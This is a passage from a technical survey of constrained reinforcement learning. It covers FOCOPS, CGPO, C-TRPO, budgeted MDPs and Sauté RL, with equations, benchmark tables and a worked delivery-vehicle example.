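$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\lambda A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{T}\Big),$$

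where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, $\lambda$ is the multiplier on cost and $T$ controls the size of the change. The algorithm, known as FOCOPS, then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient steps. It skips states where the network has already moved too far and stops the update when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$.

The policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the same worst-case bound as CPO, but only with the exact values of $\lambda$ and $T$, which take too much computation to find. Zhang and colleagues instead fix $T$ and adjust $\lambda$ with the usual primal-dual rule, and the network only approximates $\pi^*$. The practical algorithm is therefore closer to a Lagrangian method than the theory implies. On the two routes, each update multiplies the odds of driving fast by $e^{(6-4\lambda)/T}$, while $\lambda$ rises whenever the fast share is above 25%. These rules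 can make the share oscillate around 25%, as gradient steps on the Lagrangian do.

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* tested its method, FOCOPS, on six simulated robots with speed limits, using ten seeds for each. The budgets corresponded to half the speed an unconstrained PPO controller had reached.

| Robot | Budget | CPO: reward | CPO: cost | FOCOPS: reward | FOCOPS: cost |
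|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,406 | 100.25 | 1,830 | 102.75 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,471 | 150.05 | 1,612 | 152.36 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,167 | 80.39 | 1,953 | 81.84 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 3,953 | 15.83 | 4,530 | 18.63 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 20.3 | 23.88 | 31.9 | 25.29 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 1,040 | 78.12 | 2,486 | 81.27 |

FOCOPS earned between 10% and 139% more reward than CPO. CPO ended within the budget on all six robots, while FOCOPS finished 0.2% over on HalfCheetah and 3% over on Swimmer. In every task, at least one of two Lagrangian baselines also earned more average reward than CPO, so CPO's caution substantially reduced its reward. The Swimmer began over its budget, violating the assumption that training starts within it, and FOCOPS corrected this only as the multiplier rose.

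### Limits on undiscounted runs of fixed length

In most benchmarks, the budget applies to the undiscounted sum of costs over a run of fixed length, but CPO and related methods predict a discounted cost over an infinite run. Because discounting gives late violations little weight, an update that moves violations from early to late in the run seems to make the policy much safer, although the total number of violations is unchanged.

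Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, measured how well the advantage-based method predicts changes in the undiscounted cost. Its error was sometimes larger than the change itself, which makes the prediction worse than assuming no change at all. They replace it with a gradient of the actual finite sum:

$$J_c(\theta+\Delta)\approx J_c(\theta)+\Delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta J_c(\theta).$$

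Constrained gradient-based policy optimisation (CGPO) obtains this gradient from a differentiable simulator, which computes how a small change in an action affects every later state and cost. It maximises the predicted reward within the predicted budget while limiting the squared length of $\Delta$ to $\hat\delta$. The cost can then exceed the budget by at most $\tfrac12\epsilon\hat\delta$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the curvature of the cost along the step. This bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but the curvature is unknown and may be large in long runs. CGPO therefore compares predicted with actual changes after each update and shrinks the trust region if they disagree.

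Dai and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with limits on position or speed. The table gives the share of updates in the safety-critical region that violated the constraint. APPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra quadratic term that damps oscillation.

| Method | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 12.0% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| APPO | 6.6% | 46.0% | 18.3% | 9.5% |
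| CPO | 6.0% | 30.7% | – | 24.6% |
| CGPO | 4.0% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 6.4% |

CPO has no entry for HalfCheetah because it never found a good feasible policy there. CGPO had the fewest violations in every task, but between 4% and 14% of its updates still broke the limit. Its estimates were less accurate for HalfCheetah, whose dynamics are harder to differentiate. For two tasks without a differentiable simulator, Dai and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the dynamics and used its gradients. This worked but took more time and computation, and on a real robot the accuracy of the predicted costs would depend on the learned model.

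### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that CPO oscillates around the limit because its advantage estimates are noisy and because the cost constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the boundary. Their method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier to the divergence that defines the trust region. If $x_k$ is the unspent budget of the current policy and $x$ that of the new one, a logarithmic barrier adds

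$$\beta\Big(\frac{x_k}{x}-1-\log\frac{x_k}{x}\Big),$$

which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. No policy at or beyond the budget can then lie in the trust region.

With $\beta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, an update can use at most about 13% of the unspent budget. The vehicle's share of fast trips would therefore approach 25% in smaller and smaller steps without reaching it, and using 90% of the initially unspent budget would take at least 17 updates. This barrier slows the approach but causes no permanent loss of reward because, unlike a barrier in the objective, it does not change which policy is best.

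The exact method never violates the constraint if it starts from a safe policy. But the barrier depends on the new policy's expected cost, which the algorithm can only estimate, so a practical update can still leave the safe set. When this happens, C-TRPO takes a recovery step, as CPO does. In experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, C-TRPO achieved competitive returns with smaller violations than common alternatives.

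More recent successors have partly dropped the goal of safe training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) approximates C-TRPO with first-order updates. To reach better final performance, it allows unsafe policies during training, with a penalty that can increase over time.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) considers a budget of zero and shows that CPO's recovery step can lead to a poor final policy. In its example, a controller can earn reward only by going to a second state, where one of the two actions incurs a cost. The best policy goes there and chooses the other action. But if the initial policy sometimes chooses the costly action, going to the second state more often would increase the expected cost, so CPO never raises the probability of going there. The final reward is therefore limited by how often the initial policy went there.

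To address this, Wagner and colleagues require only a fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and use the remaining freedom to improve reward. Requiring the full reduction gives CPO again. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the exact version of their method converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost. Every intermediate policy may exceed the zero budget. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm.

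## Policies that take the budget as an input

Most of the methods described so far train a policy for one budget. If the operator later wants an expected cost of at most 0.5 instead of 1, the designer has to retrain the policy. In the two-route example, one rule covers every budget $d$: take the fast route with probability $d/4$, up to 1. A budgeted Markov decision process (BMDP) extends this idea to tasks with many steps. Its solution is one policy that takes the budget as an input and solves the CMDP for every budget in a range.

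A budget can change after training. *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a swarm of reconnaissance drones, in which each drone should take fewer risks as the swarm loses members. A car's owner might also want more cautious driving on some days than on others.

The designer could instead train a separate policy for each of several budgets. Each policy needs its own Lagrange multiplier, and the designer has to simulate the trained policies to measure how many violations they incur. As with the two routes, there may be no multiplier that produces a policy matching the operator's budget.

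### The finite model of Boutilier and Lu

The BMDP comes from online advertising. Solving a CMDP shows how best to spend a given advertising budget on a customer, but it does not help the advertiser choose that budget or divide money among customers. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2016), therefore made the value of a state a function of the budget available there. They assume finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, and at least one zero-cost action in every state.

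Let $V_t(s,d)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ with $t$ steps left and a budget of $d$. If the policy may choose only one action in each state, it satisfies

$$V_t(s,d)=\max_{a,\;d_{s'}\ge 0}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t-1}(s',d_{s'})\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d_{s'}\le d .$$

The policy chooses an action and assigns a budget $d_{s'}$ to each possible next state. The cost of the action plus the average of these budgets must not exceed $d$.

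Without randomisation, the value is a step function of the budget, as in the example of the two routes. Randomising makes the function concave, and for runs of finite length it is also piecewise linear. For infinite runs it is still concave and never decreases as the budget grows.

To calculate the curve for an action, the algorithm collects the segments of the curves of all possible next states, sorts them by reward per unit of budget, highest first, and allocates the budget in that order. Suppose each run starts at a depot, where the vehicle gets one of two jobs with equal probability. The urgent job is the usual choice between the two routes. The ordinary job is the same except that the fast route gives a reward of 5 instead of 10. A unit of budget adds 1.5 to the reward on the urgent job and 0.25 on the ordinary one, so the urgent job comes first. With a budget of 1 at the depot, the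 algorithm assigns 2 to the urgent job and 0 to the ordinary one, which averages to 1. The vehicle takes the fast route on half of its urgent jobs, and its expected reward is $0.5\times7+0.5\times4=5.5$.

When the urgent job comes up, the vehicle has to act on its assigned budget of 2, although the budget for the whole run was 1. Boutilier and Lu stress this point. The policy must follow the budgets that the calculation assigned, and these may be larger or smaller than the amount left after subtracting past costs. (Methods that do subtract the cost actually incurred behave differently.)

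The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a model of online shopping with 15 states, five levels of advertising and 50 steps, the exact curves had about 3,070 segments per state and took 1,055 seconds to compute. Merging segments with nearly equal slopes for the first 45 steps, and computing only the last five steps exactly, cut the total time to 29 seconds. The largest error was 0.21, where the true value was about 59.

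The curves let an advertiser shift money to the customers who respond most to it. Boutilier and Lu spread 1,000 simulated customers over 12 states of the shopping model and divided a total budget among them by the same rule of reward per unit of budget. Across four total budgets, this gave 8% to 13% more value than an equal split.

The limit still applies only to expected spending. In one simulation with a budget of 10 for each of 1,000 customers, the policy spent 10.01 per customer on average but more than 10 on 32.7% of them. Total spending exceeded the overall budget in 13 of 30 simulations, once by 11.7%. An advertiser can usually tolerate this variation, unlike an operator whose budget limits collisions.

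### Adding the budget to the state and the action

Boutilier and Lu's algorithm lists and sorts all possible next states, which is impossible in a continuous space, and it needs to know the transition probabilities. Carrara and colleagues set out to remove both restrictions in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*. They make the budget part of an ordinary decision process by extending the state to $(s,d)$, where $d$ is the current budget, and the action to $(a,d')$, where $d'$ is the budget for the next step. After the policy chooses $(a,d')$ and the environment moves to $s'$, the new extended state is $(s',d')$.

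The reward and the cost remain separate, so every value function has two components. $V_r^\pi(s,d)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ from the extended state, and $V_c^\pi(s,d)$ is its expected cost. Carrara and colleagues define an optimal policy in three stages:

1. It must keep its expected cost within the budget, $V_c^\pi(s,d)\le d$.
2. Among the policies that do so, it must have the highest expected reward.
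3. If several policies tie on reward, it must have the lowest expected cost among them.

The third stage matters when the budget is large. Suppose that a scenic route also gives a reward of 10, at an expected cost of 5. With a budget of 6, both this route and the fast one pass the first two stages, and the third selects the fast route because its expected cost is only 4.

In the published reviews of the paper by Carrara and colleagues, one reviewer asked why the order could not be reversed, with cost minimised first. The vehicle would then always take the slow route, whatever its budget. Another reviewer asked how an operator can enforce a particular budget if the policy picks a new one at every step. The operator sets the budget at the start of the run, and the policy may choose only later budgets that keep the expected cost of the whole run within that initial budget.

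In the finite model, Boutilier and Lu assign a separate budget to each possible next state, whereas here the policy picks a single number before the next state is known. At the depot, it would have to pass on the same budget for both jobs. If it passes on 1, the vehicle takes the fast route 25% of the time on either job, for an expected reward of $(5.5+4.25)/2=4.875$ instead of 5.5, and randomising the number does not improve on this. The reward is lower because the vehicle also spends budget on the ordinary job, where the fast route adds little reward. If the fast route gave no extra reward there, the policy could pass on 2 and the vehicle would spend it only on urgent jobs.

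### The budgeted Bellman operator

In an ordinary MDP, dynamic programming starts from any estimate of the value of each action in each state and improves it repeatedly. Each round replaces an action's value with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This update is called the Bellman optimality operator.

The budgeted version does the same with both components. Let $Q=(Q_r,Q_c)$ contain the estimated reward and cost of each extended action in each extended state. The operator $\mathcal T$ gives the new estimate

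$$\mathcal TQ\big((s,d),(a,d')\big)=\begin{pmatrix}r(s,a)\\c(s,a)\end{pmatrix}+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;\mathbb{E}_{(a',d'')\sim\pi_Q(\cdot\mid s',d')}\Big[Q\big((s',d'),(a',d'')\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_Q$ is the greedy policy, the one that looks best according to the estimate $Q$. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum.

In an ordinary MDP the greedy policy simply takes the action with the highest value. Here it has to solve a small constrained problem in every extended state. It looks for a probability distribution $\rho$ over extended actions that solves

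$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(a,d')\sim\rho}\big[Q_r\big((s,d),(a,d')\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{(a,d')\sim\rho}\big[Q_c\big((s,d),(a,d')\big)\big]\le d ,$$

and it takes the solution with the lowest expected cost if there is a tie. One round of dynamic programming therefore contains a separate optimisation for every state and budget.

### Solving the greedy step with a convex hull

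Each extended action can be plotted as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. Choosing randomly between two actions gives a point on the line segment between theirs. The best attainable trade-offs therefore lie on the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

Suppose a medium route joins the other two, with an expected cost of 3 and a reward of 6. The points are (0, 4) for slow, (3, 6) for medium and (4, 10) for fast, and the budget is 1. The algorithm of Carrara and colleagues then works as follows:

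1. It finds the point with the highest reward, here the fast route, and discards every point with a higher cost. None of the three has one.
2. It computes the upper edge of the hull. The line from slow to fast has a height of $4+1.5\times3=8.5$ at a cost of 3. The medium route gives only 6 there, so it drops out.
3. It finds the two neighbouring corners on either side of the budget, which are the slow route at 0 and the fast route at 4.
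4. It mixes them so that the expected cost equals the budget. The fast route gets probability $(1-0)/(4-0)=0.25$, and the expected reward is $0.75\times4+0.25\times10=5.5$.

Without the hull, an algorithm might mix the slow and medium routes, whose costs are closest to the budget. It would then take the medium route a third of the time and earn only 4.67.

In a multi-step task, each point pairs an action with a next budget. Carrara and colleagues use a grid of budgets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so a car with five possible manoeuvres has 505 points in each state. The two corners can have the same manoeuvre but different next budgets, in which case the policy randomises only how much risk it may take later.

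The reviewers found this procedure hard to follow. One asked how the budget could lie between the costs of two points when every action should respect it. Only the average cost has to respect it. Another questioned a comment in the pseudo-code that the budget is always respected when the search finds no pair of corners and falls back on the action with the highest reward. That is correct if every corner costs less than the budget. But if estimation errors put every corner above the budget, the pseudo-code still selects the action with the highest reward, which may be the riskiest. Carrara and colleagues assume that some policy can meet each budget, which rules this out for exact values but not for estimated ones. At a budget of 0, it would happen if every point had even a small positive cost estimate.

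### What the theory guarantees

Carrara and colleagues prove that the optimal value function $Q^*$ is a fixed point of the operator, $\mathcal TQ^*=Q^*$. The greedy policy for $Q^*$ is optimal for all states and budgets at once. The proof assumes that the policy stays within the budget it passes on, whichever state comes next, so the result does not recover the 5.5 that separate budgets achieve at the depot.

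In an ordinary MDP, repeatedly applying the Bellman operator converges to its fixed point from any starting estimate. This is because the operator is a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most $\gamma$. The budgeted operator for a fixed policy is also a contraction. The optimality operator $\mathcal T$ is not a contraction in any BMDP with at least two actions, so this argument does not guarantee that the algorithm will find its fixed point.

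The counterexample relies on a budget that is only just large enough. In the first estimate, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky action has reward $1/\gamma$ and cost 0.01. The second estimate has the same rewards, but both costs are 0.01 higher. A budget of 0.01 allows the risky action every time under the first estimate, but only the safe action under the second. After one round, the two estimates of reward differ by $\gamma\times1/\gamma=1$, a hundred times the original difference of 0.01. A smaller shift in cost can make this factor arbitrarily large.

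Because $\mathcal T$ is not a contraction in general, dynamic programming is not guaranteed to converge, and $Q^*$ may not be the only fixed point it could converge to. However, $\mathcal T$ is a contraction on a restricted class of smooth value functions. In this class, if two extended actions in the same state differ in cost by $x$, they differ in reward by at most $Lx$, for some slope $L<1/\gamma-1$. There, $\mathcal T$ multiplies the distance between two value functions by at most $\gamma(L+1)$, which is below 1.

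The condition is strict. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slope has to stay below about 0.11, but the slope for the two routes is 1.5. Counting each unit of cost as 20 would reduce it to 0.075. But with $\gamma=1$ the limit is 0, so no choice of units allows any trade-off between reward and cost. Contraction on the class also ensures convergence only if each round produces another function in the class, which the proof sketch in the preprint by Carrara and colleagues does not show.

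The positive result was only a conjecture in the preprint. One reviewer objected that without a contraction, the later algorithms might not be legitimate, and raised the paper's score after the authors proved the conjecture. Another asked when to avoid the method. According to the paper, the method is likely to converge when $Q^*$ is smooth but could diverge when $Q^*$ is too steep, and penalizing large network weights encourages smoothness. The estimates converged in the experiments.

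### Learning from recorded transitions

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the operator has to work with samples. Budgeted Fitted-Q extends Fitted-Q, a method from 2005 that turns dynamic programming into a series of regression problems. It starts with a set of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, a next budget, the reward and cost that followed, and the next state. It then repeats three steps:

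1. For the next state in each transition, a neural network estimates the reward and cost of every action with every next budget on the grid, and the hull procedure finds the best mixture.
2. The target for the transition is its recorded reward and cost, plus $\gamma$ times the estimated reward and cost of that mixture.
3. The algorithm trains the network to reproduce all the targets.

The network takes the state and the next budget as inputs. It does not need the current budget, because that affects only the greedy policy's choice of action, not the action's outcome. The next budget first passes through a small layer of its own, since a single number might otherwise have little influence beside many state coordinates. The hull calculations take most of the time, and Carrara and colleagues distribute them over several processors.

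Carrara and colleagues tested an earlier version in their 2018 paper, with regression trees instead of a neural network. An agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid in which a quarter of the cells contained holes. Falling into a hole ended the run with a cost of 1, so the budget limited the probability of falling. Over 30 random layouts, the policy stayed within every budget from 0 to 0.67 and used nearly all of it. Above 0.67, the probability of falling stopped rising because taking more risk didn't increase the reward. Ordinary Fitted-Q with a fixed penalty for falling was very cautious at penalties of 100 and 10,000 and very risky at 1 and 10, so none of these penalties produced a policy for a budget such as 0.3.

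### Exploring at every level of risk

The recorded transitions have to cover both cautious and risky behaviour. The usual exploration rule mixes random actions with those that currently seem to give the most reward. Under this rule, most of the data would soon come from the fast route, and the network would learn little about policies for small budgets.

For each run, Carrara and colleagues draw a starting budget at random from the whole range. At each step, the policy either follows the current greedy policy for its budget or draws a random action and next budget. The random choices must not raise the budget on average. After each batch of runs, the algorithm retrains the network on all the data and continues with the improved greedy policy.

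The policy can exceed its budget while it collects data during training, because the exploration rule limits the average budget that the policy passes on but not the cost of the random actions themselves. The method therefore does not provide the safety during training that constrained policy optimisation aims for, and it is better suited to a simulator or existing records.

### Corridors, dialogue and driving

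The 2019 experiments used three simulated tasks.

| Task | Source of cost | Length of run | Recorded transitions | Training runs | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Entering the risky corridor | 9 steps | 5,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Dialogue | User hangs up | Up to 10 turns | 5,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Driving | Time in the opposite lane | 15 seconds | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9 |

The first task tested exploration in a maze where the agent could take either of two corridors. The risky corridor offered large rewards but was costly to enter, while the safe one cost nothing and earned little. The usual exploration rule collected data mostly in the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. With exploration at all levels of risk, the data covered both corridors and the policy did well across the whole range of budgets. As the budget rose, the agent shifted gradually from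 the safe corridor to the risky one, which a deterministic policy could not do.

In the dialogue task, a system had to fill in a form with three entries, such as the area, price range and cuisine of a restaurant. It could ask the user to speak, with a 60% chance of misunderstanding each sentence, or to type on a keypad, which caused no errors but might make the user hang up. The policy kept within all its budgets. Carrara and colleagues show two failed dialogues with the same trained policy. With a budget of 0, the system never asked for the keypad and ran out of turns before completing the form. With a budget of 0.5, it asked for the keypad when speech recognition was uncertain, and the user hung up at the third request.

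The lack of a contraction matters less in this task because the state records how far the dialogue has progressed and no dialogue lasts more than ten turns. Exact dynamic programming therefore settles the values for the last turn after one round, those for the turn before it after two, and all of them within ten. The experiment used eleven rounds, although regression errors can still remain.

In the driving task, a car was on a two-lane road behind slow vehicles, with oncoming traffic in the other lane. The reward was proportional to speed, and the cost was the share of the run the car spent in the opposite lane. With a budget of 1, the car moved into the opposite lane at once and drove as fast as it could, swerving to avoid oncoming vehicles. With a budget of 0.2, it sometimes overtook and then quickly returned to its lane. With a budget of 0, it mostly drove slowly in its own lane.

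A budget of 0 should mean no time in the opposite lane, but the policy's expected cost at that budget was about 0.1, meaning it spent a tenth of the time there, or 1.5 seconds of a 15-second run. Carrara and colleagues attribute the excess to underestimated costs, which could come from using sampled transitions instead of true averages or from errors in the neural network. The greedy step makes such errors worse because it selects for high reward among mixtures whose estimated cost fits the budget, so it favours manoeuvres whose cost the network underestimates. Wu and colleagues found the same kind of bias in off-policy methods with Lagrange multipliers.

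The discount factor of 0.9 also changes what the larger budgets mean. If the car makes one decision per second, spending a whole run in the opposite lane has a discounted cost of about 0.53. A budget of 0.6 appears to let the car spend 60% of its time there, but would then permit the whole run. Discounting cannot explain the excess at a budget of 0, since any time in the opposite lane has a positive cost with or without it.

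In the dialogue and driving tasks, Carrara and colleagues compared the method with ten Fitted-Q policies, each trained on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost with a different value of $\lambda$. The single budgeted policy earned almost as much reward at a given cost as the ten policies and varied less between training runs. One reviewer noted that the paper's introduction, unlike this comparison, left out the existing option of using a set of ordinary solutions. The practical gain is that the operator trains one policy instead of ten and can set the budget directly.

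### Continuous states but a finite set of actions

The states in these tasks are continuous, but there are only a few discrete actions. In driving, for example, the state consists of the positions and speeds of all the vehicles, and the car can change to the left or right lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Lower-level controllers turn each choice into steering and acceleration.

The method depends on this list of actions because the network has a separate output for each one and the hull procedure compares every combination of action and next budget. A robot arm with seven motors and ten torque levels per motor would have ten million actions and about a billion points in each state. A version for continuous actions would need another way to find the corners of the hull, such as a second network that proposes an action and a next budget for each trade-off between reward and cost. It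 would also have to keep the mixture as a choice between two distinct actions, as when the vehicle must steer either left or right at a fork.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid computing the hull by giving the policy the Lagrange multiplier as an input instead of the budget. Other methods use fixed datasets to learn policies that take a budget as an input. A designer can also keep the finite list of actions, as in the driving task, and apply the budget only to the choice of manoeuvre. The budget then covers only the risks of that choice, so the controllers that steer the car need their own safety limits.

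## Tracking the remaining budget during a run

The budgeted policies of Carrara and colleagues choose the budget for the next step in advance and never subtract the cost a run incurs. A run that has just had an accident can therefore continue with the same budget as one that has not. This is enough to enforce a limit on the average cost across runs, but a controller that must keep every run within the budget has to track the cost incurred so far, as the left-right example of Castellano and colleagues showed.

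### The remaining budget as part of the state

Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, takes its name from "safety augmented" and adds the remaining budget to the state. Write $z_t$ for the remaining budget at step $t$. It starts at $d$ and then follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d .$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. A cost at the next step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same cost now, so the same budget allows more of it. With $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 1 becomes 0.505 after a cost of 0.5, and a budget of 1 doubles over 69 steps without any cost. Sootla and colleagues used a cost discount factor of 1 in all their Sauté RL experiments, which makes the update a plain subtraction.

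The method also changes the reward:

$$\tilde r_n(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0 .\end{cases}$$

A run that has exceeded its budget cannot recover, so the penalty $n$ applies at every remaining step. The result is an unconstrained MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. A few lines of code around the simulator update $z$, pass it to the policy and replace the reward. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier or separate cost critic, since the value function for $\tilde r_n$ already reflects the risk of exceeding the budget.

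The budget enters only as the starting value of $z$, so training with random starting values gives one policy for a range of budgets. The solution of a BMDP also covers a range of budgets, but here the limit is meant to hold in every run.

### Why a finite penalty only approximates the limit

Sootla and colleagues prove their results for continuous states and actions under three assumptions. The set of actions must be compact, as it is when each motor's torque lies between two fixed limits. The distribution of the next state must vary continuously with the current state and action. The reward must be bounded, and wherever it jumps, the boundary point must have the higher value. The modified reward meets this last condition because a remaining budget of exactly 0 still counts as safe.

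For any finite $n$, the modified problem then satisfies the usual Bellman equation, and some optimal policy depends only on $s$ and $z$. As $n$ grows, the best achievable total falls steadily towards its value under an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite total, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1, and no other policy that does so earns more.

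No algorithm can train with an infinite penalty, and the theorem about finite penalties concerns the value of the best policy, not its safety. Suppose the vehicle with two routes takes one more step after its trip, so that a run over the budget of 1 receives the penalty $n$ once. The fast route is worth $10-0.4n$ and the slow route 4. If $n$ is below 15, the best policy is to always drive fast, which goes over budget in 40% of runs. If $n$ is above 15, the slow route is best. But if the chance of an accident were 0.1%, the fast route would be worth $10-0.001n$, and $n$ would have to exceed 6,000. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities therefore cannot tell whether the penalty is large enough.

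The theorem also assumes that some policy can meet the limit, which may not be true under unbounded disturbances. Gaussian noise, which Sootla and colleagues mention as satisfying their continuity assumption, is unbounded. If no policy can meet the limit, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, so the limiting problem ranks a careful policy no higher than a reckless one. With a finite penalty, the careful policy still scores higher, which is one advantage of the approximation.

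### Experiments with Sauté RL

The first task was to swing a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of angles, with a budget of 30 per run. Sootla and colleagues added Sauté RL to PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. They trained each combination with five random seeds and tested every policy on 100 runs. No test run went over the budget, but CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms all had runs that did. The 500 test runs for each Sauté RL combination are still consistent with about a 0.6% chance of going over the budget.

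When a limit applies only to the average, runs can still differ widely, even if the dynamics are deterministic. On a double pendulum task, CPO and the Lagrangian method stayed within the budget of 40 on average, but used much more of it from some starting positions than from others. Sauté RL sets the same limit for every starting position.

The table below shows costs recorded during training on two other tasks. The budget was 10 in Reacher, where a robot arm had to avoid an unsafe region, and about 20 in Car Goal, where a wheeled robot had to reach a target beside a hazard. All the methods build on TRPO.

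| Method | Reacher: mean cost | Reacher: 99th percentile | Car Goal: mean cost | Car Goal: 99th percentile | Car Goal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 68 | 2.96 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 6.4 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 64 | 2.91 |
| PID multiplier | 5.7 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 83 | 2.91 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 73 | 2.91 |
| CVaR limit (worst 1%) | 7.8 | 17.4 | 1.0 | 39 | 2.72 |
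| Sauté RL | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.81 |

Sauté RL was the only method whose 99th percentile stayed within the budget on both tasks, and it lost little return. However, the budget for Car Goal was close to the average cost of the unconstrained controller, so a limit on the average hardly restricted the other methods. Sauté RL also did not keep every run within the budget. At least 99% of its runs on Car Goal had no cost, yet the mean was 0.22, so the remaining runs must have had an average cost of about 22 or more. Sootla and colleagues also fixed the position of the hazard, because random layouts might have included some that no policy could solve safely.

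In tests where the policy could not see $z$, it left much of the budget unused on the double pendulum and performed much worse. On the swing-up task, it did nearly as well as it had with $z$, because all runs started from similar positions and had similar budgets left at any given time.

The size of the penalty, $n$, also mattered. Rewards on the double pendulum were roughly between 0 and 1 per step, and the main experiments used $n=200$. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but some of these runs reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training. In theory, the penalty should be as large as possible, but a neural network may not learn well from rewards that differ so much in size.

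A policy trained on the double pendulum with a budget of 60 performed about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although it exceeded the limit in a few runs. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better.

Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training. The policy learns about the penalty by exceeding the budget, so early runs need a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm. Each additional constraint also adds a coordinate to the state, which can slow learning.

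### The smallest sufficient budget

A remaining budget of 0 doesn't by itself determine which actions are safe. Suppose a robot can enter a narrow corridor without damage but will scrape a wall once on its way out. If its remaining budget is 0, it must not enter. Sauté RL has to learn from penalties that such actions are unsafe. Castellano and colleagues calculate this directly for problems with finitely many states and actions, where each step causes either one unit of damage or none.

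Their minimal budget $k(s,a)$ is the smallest remaining budget with which the controller can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of finishing within its limit. It satisfies

$$k(s,a)=\max_{s'\ \text{possible}}\Big[\,c(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k(s',a')\Big],$$

where $c(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The controller chooses its next action to need as little budget as possible, but it has to allow for the worst next state. A policy keeps every run within the limit exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget.

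The calculation starts with $k=0$ everywhere and applies the equation repeatedly. In the corridor, the first round gives a minimal budget of 1 for leaving, and the second gives 1 for entering. The starting value matters because the equation has many solutions. Adding 1 to every entry of a solution gives another solution, which would make the controller too cautious.

Extended to larger costs, the same rule gives a minimal budget of 10 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one. The probability of an accident plays no part, as long as it is above zero. This makes the minimal budget easier to learn than an expected cost, because the learner only needs to know which transitions can happen. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

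$$N\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

samples of each action in each state are enough to observe them all with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 5 actions, $\mu=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 1,450 samples per pair. The number does not grow with the length of the run. But a transition with a probability of one in a million would raise it to about 14.5 million, and observing a dangerous transition means causing the damage, so the samples should come from a simulator.

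In a continuous space this bound is not finite, since there are infinitely many states and any single next state usually has probability zero. A designer could divide the space into cells, but one rare transition between two cells can change the minimal budget of every action that leads to it.

### Why limits on every run are hard to optimise

Minimal budgets identify the safe actions, but finding the safe policy with the highest reward can be much harder. Suppose a delivery vehicle receives $N$ job offers in a fixed order, each with a known reward and cost, and must keep its total cost within the budget. Choosing the jobs with the highest total reward is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even though nothing is random. The problem is just as hard if the limit applies to the running total at every step, because the running total never falls.

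A limit on expected cost removes this difficulty. The vehicle can choose jobs by reward per unit of cost, as in Boutilier and Lu's method, and accept the last one with a probability that makes the expected cost equal the budget. It can't randomize this way if every run must stay within the limit.

Tracking the remaining budget helps when only a few values are possible. With 50 jobs, whole-number costs and a budget of 100, a table of about 5,000 entries gives the best decision for every job and remaining budget. If the costs have many decimal places, the number of possible remaining budgets can double with each job and reach about $10^{15}$ after all 50.

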